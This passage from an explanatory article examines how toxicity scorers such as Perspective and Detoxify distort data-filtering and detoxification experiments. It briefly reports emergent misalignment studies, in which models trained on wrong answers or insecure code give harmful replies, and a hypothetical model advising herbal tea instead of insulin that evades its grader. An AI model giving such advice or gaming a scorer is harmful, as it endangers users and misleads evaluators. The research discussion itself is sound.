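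Chehbouni and colleagues also tested one confounder by removing every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms and training the models again. GPT-2's refusal rate fell from 33.7% to 23.2% on safe prompts and from 61.2% to 49.2% on unsafe ones. The identity terms, or the conversations containing them, therefore seem to have caused some of the unnecessary refusals. However, refusals of unsafe prompts fell by a similar amount, so GPT-2 seems to have become less likely to refuse in general rather than better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Pythia, by contrast, refused slightly more safe prompts after the change.

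Topic can also explain differences in toxicity scores when the score is the outcome being measured. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) used Detoxify's *original* model to compare posts from Reddit forums that appear in Google's search results with posts from forums that don't. Posts from the missing forums scored as more toxic, but the paper suggests that this may be because many of those forums are about adult content. Google could be hiding hostile forums, sexual ones or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

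### Who appears in the high-scoring group

Filters based on toxicity scores also change how often a collection mentions particular kinds of people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of web text and counted the mentions of real people that each would remove. The table gives the results for four of the filters:

| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed |
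|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Classifier trained on Jigsaw data | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| *profanity-check*, a free classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| List of rude and sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% |

Three of the filters removed women about two to four times as often as men. Sexual content seems to be a large part of the reason. Among the Western women removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common for Western women in the samples as a whole. Perspective removed women and men at nearly equal rates, so the paper's claim that such filters always remove women more often seems too strong for Perspective.

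When an experiment compares high-scoring with low-scoring text, the two sets will often also differ in how often they mention women. If a model trained on the high-scoring text later wrote about women mainly in sexual terms, the cause could be the share of pornography in its training text rather than hostility towards women. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't test Detoxify, but one of the classifiers above was trained on data from the company that supplied Detoxify's training data.

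The choice of classifier also changes which text is labeled "harmful". *profanity-check* flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Jigsaw-trained classifier flagged. Two research teams running the same experiment on the same collection with different classifiers could therefore train their models on largely different text.

### Cut-offs also change the amount of text

When researchers choose a threshold, they decide how extreme the selected documents are and also how many there are. Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, gave copies of GPT-2 further training on the bottom 2% and bottom 5% of a sample of web pages, ranked by Perspective. They then tested the models on 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text:

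| Training text | Average score | Size | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond GPT-2's own | – | – | 38.9% |
| Bottom 2% | 0.014 | 290 MB | 16.5% |
| Bottom 5% | 0.024 | 722 MB | 11.2% |

The model trained on the bottom 5% was less toxic than the one trained on the bottom 2%, even though its training text had a higher toxicity score. The difference is almost four standard errors, which account for chance in the prompts but not in the training. The likely reason is that the 5% model had about two and a half times as much further training. Someone who compared only these two models could conclude that slightly more toxic text makes a model less toxic.

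Subsets with equal numbers of documents can also contain different amounts of text. In Park and Rudzicz's figures, the top 5% took up 981 MB, 36% more than the bottom 5%, presumably because high-scoring pages tend to be longer.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran a much larger experiment on cut-offs. They removed every document in C4 above a given Perspective score, using five different thresholds, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on what remained each time. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents. The last column shows how well the models did on a wide range of question-answering tasks, relative to the model trained on all of C4:

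| Documents removed | Text remaining | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

Performance falls fairly steadily as the filter gets stricter. Longpre and colleagues point out that this may be because the models had less text to learn from. But the inverse filter removed 8% of the text and performance went up, which is good evidence that having less text isn't the whole explanation. The text removed by the toxicity filters therefore seems to have been more useful than average.

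The high-scoring documents in C4 may have helped with question answering for reasons other than their toxicity. They were 2.5 times as long as average, five times as profane and 4.6 times as sexually explicit, but a separate quality classifier also rated their writing as better. Longpre and colleagues think books may partly explain this, since they combine careful editing with strong language and erotic scenes. A filter that removed only hate speech and threats might do much less damage to question answering.

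The same experiments show that the toxicity of a model's output can change even when no one selects the training data by toxicity. Removing either low-quality or high-quality text made the models more likely to write toxic text. Removing books from the Pile lowered the measure of toxic output by 6.2, while removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2. So models trained on two groups of documents with different shares of books will probably differ in toxicity for that reason alone.

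Longpre and colleagues state that they use "toxic" for any document that triggers the classifier, whether or not a human reader would agree. This definition makes their results much harder to mistake for a finding about harm.

### Choosing by toxicity and then measuring harm

Toxicity scores can affect an experiment even if its final measurement is of harm. Language models trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, sometimes give harmful replies on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, wanted strongly misaligned models, so they had to choose how many wrong answers to train on. In earlier work, they had trained GPT-4o on sets of 10 to 1,000 wrong answers and scored its outputs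 with Perspective. The set of 800 gave the highest average score, 0.24, and they used that size again for three newer models.

A mean toxicity score of 0.24 is weak evidence of how harmful the outputs were. Nearly every output could have been slightly rude, or about a quarter could have been extremely abusive while the rest were harmless. Models trained on sets of other sizes might have given more dangerous advice in a polite tone. Changing the number of examples also changes how long the model trains, so comparing set sizes doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to wrong answers.

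The team then measured harm separately, as this kind of experiment requires. A language-model judge rated replies to 320 provocative prompts from 0 to 1 by how much damage they could do "if read, believed, or acted upon by a user", and only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt counted. Average harm rose from 0.07 in the original models to 0.71 in those trained on wrong trivia answers, though a typical reply would be milder. The main result therefore doesn't depend on whether toxicity is a good proxy for harm.

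A second comparison in the study is less reliable. Models trained on insecure code averaged only 0.39, and Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the kind of training data affects how misaligned a model becomes. But the amount of training also differed greatly. Three passes over 800 examples in batches of 12 gave the trivia models 200 updates, while three passes over 6,000 examples, one at a time, gave the code models 18,000. The team had also chosen the size of the trivia set because it gave high toxicity, whereas they took the code set from other researchers. These differences could explain some of the gap between 0.71 and 0.39.

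### Controls

Subset comparisons can still be useful, but a researcher has to deal with these problems when designing the experiment, because more documents or more sampled outputs won't help.

**Comparisons need a neutral group and repeated runs.** Further training can make a model more toxic even if the text is harmless. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) tested six chat models after further training on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The share of toxic outputs rose by at least 2.5 percentage points in five of them, and in Gemma-2B it rose from 1.1% to 8.8%. If 10% of Gemma-2B's outputs were toxic after training on the highest-scoring subset, that would be a rise of about nine points over the original model but only about one point over the Dolly-trained version.

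Chance differences between training runs also affect the comparison. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports the spread in harmfulness between five models that had almost the same further training. Suppose the toxicity rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across such runs. With one model per band, the standard error of the gap between two bands is 2.8 points, however many outputs the researcher samples. With five models per band, it falls to about 1.3.

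**Researchers can match the groups on topic, length and profanity.** The researcher with ten thousand harmful documents could sort them into four types, such as insults, threats, scams and dangerous instructions, then divide each type into three length ranges and each of those by whether the documents contain swearing. This would give 24 sets of about 400 documents if they were evenly spread. Taking the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenth of each set would still give about 1,000 documents per band, and the two bands would have the same mix of types, similar lengths and the same share of documents with swearing.

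Matching can remove the contrast in harm along with the confounder. In the invented example, let *r* be the correlation between harm and profanity. If the researcher takes the top and bottom tenths among documents with the same level of profanity, the gap in harm becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = 3.51 \times \frac{0.3 - 0.7r}{\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2}}$$

If harm and profanity are unrelated, matching increases the gap from 1.05 to 1.47, because swearing no longer affects the comparison. At *r* = 0.2 the gap shrinks to 0.79, and at *r* = 0.43 it disappears, which means the score was related to harm only through profanity. In that case, matching cannot make the score useful for studying harm.

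Rewriting the documents gives an even closer match. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite training texts to be less toxic while keeping their meaning. Training one model on the originals and another on the rewritten versions would show how much the wording matters, since the subjects and claims would be nearly the same. It wouldn't show the effect of harmful content, because a recipe for poison is just as dangerous when it is rewritten politely.

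The most direct way to find out whether the bands differ in harm is to have people rate a sample without seeing the scores. With 150 documents from each band, the standard error of the gap is about 0.12 standard deviations, easily small enough to distinguish a strong contrast from a weak one. The raters need a rubric about damage. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a dataset of toxic Tatar sentences has two levels, "high" for explicit profanity and open insults, and "moderate", which includes text with racist undertones. Ratings like these would agree with a toxicity classifier and reveal little about harm.

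The raters should also score each document rather than only rank them. Atil and colleagues told their students to rank harmful replies without ties, even when two were almost equally harmful. That works for comparing judges, but a ranking can't show how large the gap between two bands is.

The size of the gap in harm between the bands matters especially when interpreting a null result. Suppose the experiment finds no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.1. If the bands differ by one standard deviation of harm and the researcher has dealt with the confounders, the result rules out effects larger than about 0.1 per standard deviation. If the bands differ by only 0.2 standard deviations, an effect of 0.5 per standard deviation would still be possible.

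**It helps to add a second measure of a different kind.** Goyal and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.91 between Detoxify and Perspective scores on their models' outputs, and concluded that their findings reflected genuine toxic behaviour. The agreement makes it less likely that the findings come from a quirk of one classifier, but it's weak evidence about harm, because both classifiers learned from Jigsaw's labels. *Get more for less* (2024) uses a somewhat better combination, Perspective with OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores categories such as threats and violence separately. A language-model judge with a rubric about damage would be better still. If the top band looks worse by toxicity score but not by the judge's ratings, the experiment has probably found an effect on tone.

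**Researchers should vary the cut-offs but keep the amount of text the same.** A result that appears with the top and bottom tenths but vanishes with the top and bottom fifths may be a fluke, or may come from a few extreme documents. Taking the same number of tokens from each band, whatever the cut-off, avoids Park and Rudzicz's problem. Longpre and colleagues' inverse filter, which removes text from the other end of the ranking, is also worth copying because it helps separate the effect of *which* text the filter removes from the effect of *how much*.

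A steady trend across cut-offs is still not evidence that harm is the cause. In the invented example, moving from tenths to quarters reduces the gap in harm from 1.05 to 0.76 and the gap in profanity from 2.46 to 1.78. Both gaps shrink by 28%, so an effect of swearing would produce the same trend as an effect of harm.

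## Using one scorer to select, train and grade, and scorers that change

A subset comparison with well-matched groups can still mislead if a researcher uses Detoxify both to choose the training documents and to grade what the trained models write. The grades aren't an independent check, because Detoxify will probably make the same mistake about a model's output that it made about a similar training document. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and recommend against using the same instrument to label training data and grade the models built from it.

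### How mistakes pass through the loop

A developer might remove every training document that scores above 0.5, train a model on the rest and grade the model's outputs with the same scorer.

A friendly article about replacing insulin with herbal tea is a false negative if the classifier scores it 0.01. The filter keeps the article in the training data, and the model learns to give similar advice. When the model later recommends herbal tea instead of insulin to someone with diabetes, the same classifier scores the answer about 0.01, and the developer counts it as safe. A developer who reads only the high-scoring outputs will not see that answer.

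Suppose a classifier wrongly gives a toxicity score of 0.6 to a post in which a gay man describes his wedding, and the filter removes it from the training data along with similar posts. The model then trains on less text about gay people. If it mentions them less often as a result, its average toxicity score falls, which looks like progress. If it does mention them, the same classifier may score the output 0.6 again, and the developer may respond with a stricter filter that removes even more of these posts.

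Grading a filtered collection with the same scorer that filtered it can hide the harmful documents the scorer missed. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of 10,000 documents are harmful, and that the scorer flags 60% of the harmful documents and 5% of the others. The filter removes 600 harmful documents and 450 harmless ones. Of the 8,950 that remain, 400 (4.5%) are harmful, but the same scorer would flag none of them, however large the collection.

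A second scorer with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would flag 240 of the harmful documents and about 428 of the harmless ones, or 7.5% of the total. A researcher who knew the error rates could then recover the true share:

$$\frac{0.075 - 0.05}{0.60 - 0.05} \approx 0.045$$

Real scorers often share some mistakes, so a second one would usually find less than this. People who read a random 300 of the remaining documents would find about 13 harmful ones.

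Using the same scorer for training and grading can still show that a method changed the score as intended, as it did for Korbak and colleagues. Finding out whether the outputs are less harmful requires a different measure.

### What people thought of the detoxified text

DeepMind's researchers made this kind of check in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and tried three ways of making it less toxic:

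- **Filtering the training data.** They removed documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest cutoff left only 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering the output.** The model wrote up to four continuations, stopping at the first one that a separate BERT classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, the program returned the one with the lowest score.
- **Steering.** A small toxicity classifier used the model's internal activity to push it towards less toxic text as it wrote.

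The researchers used a separate BERT classifier for the output filter so that Perspective wouldn't both filter and grade the outputs. The two are only partly independent, because the BERT classifier was trained on Civil Comments, one of the Jigsaw datasets. For the training filter they used Perspective itself, since it best matched the target of the automatic evaluation.

The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective:

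| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Steering | 5% | 25% | 76% |
| All three | 0% | 1% | 8% |

The combined result was about six times better than the best earlier result on toxic prompts and 17 times better on non-toxic prompts. DeepMind suggests in a blog post, also called *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, that it has "exhausted this metric".

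At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per method, using the same four labels as Jigsaw's raters. The average human rating fell along with the average Perspective score, so the methods did make the text less toxic.

The agreement broke down among the outputs that still scored high. For continuations above 0.75, Perspective's average stayed at around 0.85 whatever the method, but the average human rating dropped towards zero as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false alarms. (For the model with all three methods, the sample contained only three texts in the top band, so its result means little by itself.)

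We should expect this from a method that removes toxic text more effectively than false alarms. Suppose 100 of a model's outputs score high, 80 of them toxic and 20 harmless. If detoxification eliminates 95% of the toxic ones and half of the harmless ones, 4 toxic and 10 harmless outputs remain. The number of high scores has fallen by 86%, which slightly understates the 95% fall in toxic outputs. But 10 of the remaining 14 are harmless, so a developer who keeps lowering the score will mostly be removing harmless text.

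Many of the high-scoring outputs mentioned particular groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such outputs from the model with the strictest training filter. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 randomly chosen continuations and judged 16 to be false alarms, 17 toxic and 17 unclear.

The human raters also judged toxicity rather than harm. They would probably have rated the herbal tea article non-toxic too, so this check could catch Perspective's false positives but not its most dangerous false negatives.

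### Groups and dialects that the filter removed

The researchers used loss, the average penalty per token for poor prediction, to measure how much worse the filtered models had become at predicting text. With the strictest training filter, loss rose by 7% on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and by 34% on those it scored at 0.5 or more. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

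A model that is worse at predicting abuse may be exactly what a developer wants. But the damage also differed between groups:

- Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well (3.414 and 3.412). Afterwards it was worse on the women.
- Loss rose more for text about Hispanic, African and Asian Americans than for text about European Americans. It rose most for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about them better than text about any other group.
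- Loss rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Perspective scored 27.9% of the former above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the latter.

The researchers also used these tweets as prompts. With the strictest filter, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African American English prompts and 14% of the others. The human raters saw no such gap between the dialects. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors at least as large as the difference. A developer who had only the automatic scores might have filtered even more strictly to fix a gap that didn't appear in the human ratings.

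Loss can also hide this kind of damage. If an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

A filter that blocked 99% of harmless texts about women would therefore add at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, to the loss on texts of 100 tokens, which would be easy to overlook next to a loss of 3.4. Counting how often a model mentions each group before and after filtering would make the problem obvious.

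### A filter that shares its scorer with the grader

Coalson and colleagues compared their method for reducing toxicity, IF-Guide, with a plain filter. The filter used Detoxify to score the training examples and replaced any that scored above 0.25 with clean text. Detoxify also graded the trained models. The researchers call this a best-case comparison, because the filter removes the kind of text that the grader penalises. If IF-Guide wins, it can't be because the filter and the grader defined toxicity differently.

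That treats the rival method fairly, but IF-Guide also uses Detoxify to select the examples it traces back to the training data, taking texts that score above 0.75 as toxic and those below 0.25 as harmless. Both methods therefore share the grader's definition of toxicity.

The researchers also graded the same outputs with a classifier trained on *ToxiGen*'s sentences to detect subtler toxicity. The table gives the toxicity probability for a model with a billion parameters. Two of the competing methods are DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, and RAD, which uses a separate reward model to steer the choice of each word.

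| Method | Detoxify | *ToxiGen* classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Detoxify filter | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 40.6% |
| RAD | 13.8% | 27.8% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% |

IF-Guide ranks first with both classifiers, so its lead doesn't depend on Detoxify. But its improvement is about ninefold when measured by Detoxify and less than two and a half times when measured by the second classifier. The gap between the classifiers is even larger on a set of questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, where IF-Guide's toxicity probability was 7.6% by Detoxify and 30.6% by the second classifier.

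The ranking of the filter and DPO also depends on the classifier. The filter scored better than DPO on Detoxify for all four models trained from scratch, but DPO scored better on the second classifier for three of them, though by less than a percentage point for two. The filter could have gained an advantage from being graded by the same classifier it used, or subtle toxicity could be harder for a Detoxify filter to remove. Either way, a reader who saw only the Detoxify scores would be too confident that filtering beats DPO.

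### Using the grader while writing

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses the scorer while generating text. The method makes small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, has the model complete each version, and scores the completions with Perspective. It then adjusts those numbers in the direction that lowers the score, and stops once the completion scores below 0.5.

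On 1,199 difficult prompts, the share with at least one GPT-2 Large completion scoring above 0.5 in three tries fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. The stopping rule and the metric both use Perspective with the same threshold, so the near-zero rate mainly shows that the search usually found text that Perspective did not score above 0.5.

Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that their method has access to the grader and competing methods don't, so they also scored the completions with Detoxify. Compared with RAD at similar fluency, their method's average maximum score was 25% lower by Perspective (0.156 against 0.209) but only 6% lower by Detoxify (0.114 against 0.121). On another model, Qwen3-4B, its Detoxify score was still much lower (0.091 against 0.237). Some of the improvement therefore carries over to a second scorer, though Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's labels.

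### Scores that changed after publication

Perspective also changed over time, often without announcement, so two studies may have used different versions of it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring published texts.

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, about two and a half years after its release. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% fall, though these counts give 46%. Roughly 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Gehman and colleagues had built the dataset with 25,000 texts in each quarter of the toxicity scale, but after rescoring the most toxic quarter had 5,228.

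The new scores may well be more accurate. Many of the largest drops were for prompts with non-American names or technical terms such as "Bitcoin", and many of the largest increases were for prompts with slurs. But even if the new version is better, comparing its scores with the old version's is misleading.

This happened in HELM, a public benchmark that adds language models over time. It scored each model's outputs when the model was added and kept those scores. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. On the main toxicity measure, 13 models' results changed, which led to 24 changes of rank, since a model's rank can change when others pass it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models' scores were evidently so close that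 small changes in the scorer could reorder many of them. The least toxic models mostly stayed near the top.

A scorer that becomes more lenient can also make a new method look better than an old one when their outputs are equally toxic. UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later. Its developers had compared it with rival methods using scores from a 2021 paper, so the comparison could have favored UDDIA if Perspective became more lenient between the two evaluations.

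Rescoring only the outputs makes models look less toxic than they would if researchers rescored the prompts too. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many kept the prompt labels from 2020. Their "toxic" group therefore includes thousands of prompts that the newer version scores as non-toxic.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs, date the scores and rescore older outputs before comparing methods. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore all the earlier models if the set's scores have changed. Saglam and Kalogerias followed similar advice in 2026, rerunning every rival method and rescoring all the results because Perspective changes over time.

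### What remains after Perspective closes

Perspective will be unavailable after 31 December 2026, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. A researcher who wants to add a new model to an old Perspective benchmark in 2027 will have to rescore every model with a different scorer, which is possible only if the original teams published their models' outputs.

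Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and Civil Comments, to preserve some of the record. They collected the scores between May and August 2026. The archive contains six scores for each text. It also includes the time of each query, because Perspective doesn't provide a version number. The archive identifies the texts but doesn't include them, so users have to get them from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available.

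The archive will let researchers check how closely a new scorer agrees with Perspective on the same texts. It can't provide scores for new model output, and it doesn't show what Perspective would have returned in 2020. Hartmann and colleagues advise using it only for historical comparison. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights.

Newer tools can change too. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, offers its latest model under a name that stays the same when the model changes. A language-model judge that runs on a company's servers may change or disappear, so a paper should give the exact model, settings and prompt.

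### Pinning a version of Detoxify

Detoxify avoids this problem if researchers keep a copy of the weights. The name alone isn't enough, because Unitary has updated the models since the launch:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Smaller versions of *original* and *unbiased* |
| September 2021 | New weights for *unbiased* |
| October 2021 | New weights for *multilingual*, which now returns the same toxicity categories as *unbiased*; a label in *original* changes from "identity_hate" to "identity_attack" |
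| February 2024 | Version 0.5.2 of the software package |

The September update raised the headline score for *unbiased* only from 93.64 to 93.74, but the scores of individual texts may have changed much more. The order of toxic texts relative to each other, which AUC doesn't measure, may have too. A study that sorted documents into bands with the earlier weights could sort them differently with the later ones.

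A paper should give the package version, the model, the exact weights file, the label, the cutoffs and the method for handling long texts. Ideally, it should also give a checksum for the weights file (a short code that changes if the file does).

Publishing the full-precision scores for about 100 fixed sentences would also help, because anyone repeating the study could score the same sentences first and check whether their setup matches. This would catch differences in setup, including those caused by other software, since Detoxify runs its models with a separate library and doesn't fix that library's version.

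### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

Freezing a scorer makes its results repeatable, but they can still be invalid. Two teams could run the same weights on the same documents and get identical scores, including a low toxicity score for polite instructions for making poison.

A frozen scorer becomes outdated as slurs and coded phrases change. Jigsaw therefore had a good reason to retrain Perspective, though it should have numbered the versions. Detoxify's current weights date from 2021 at the latest, so an insult that became common in 2025 may get a low score every time. Public weights also make it easier to optimise a model against the scorer, because a developer can test millions of outputs or calculate directly which changes would lower the score.

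Researchers can keep one frozen scorer for comparisons over time and check it against new human ratings for each new kind of text. If the ratings reveal a problem, they can switch to a better scorer and rescore any old outputs they still have.
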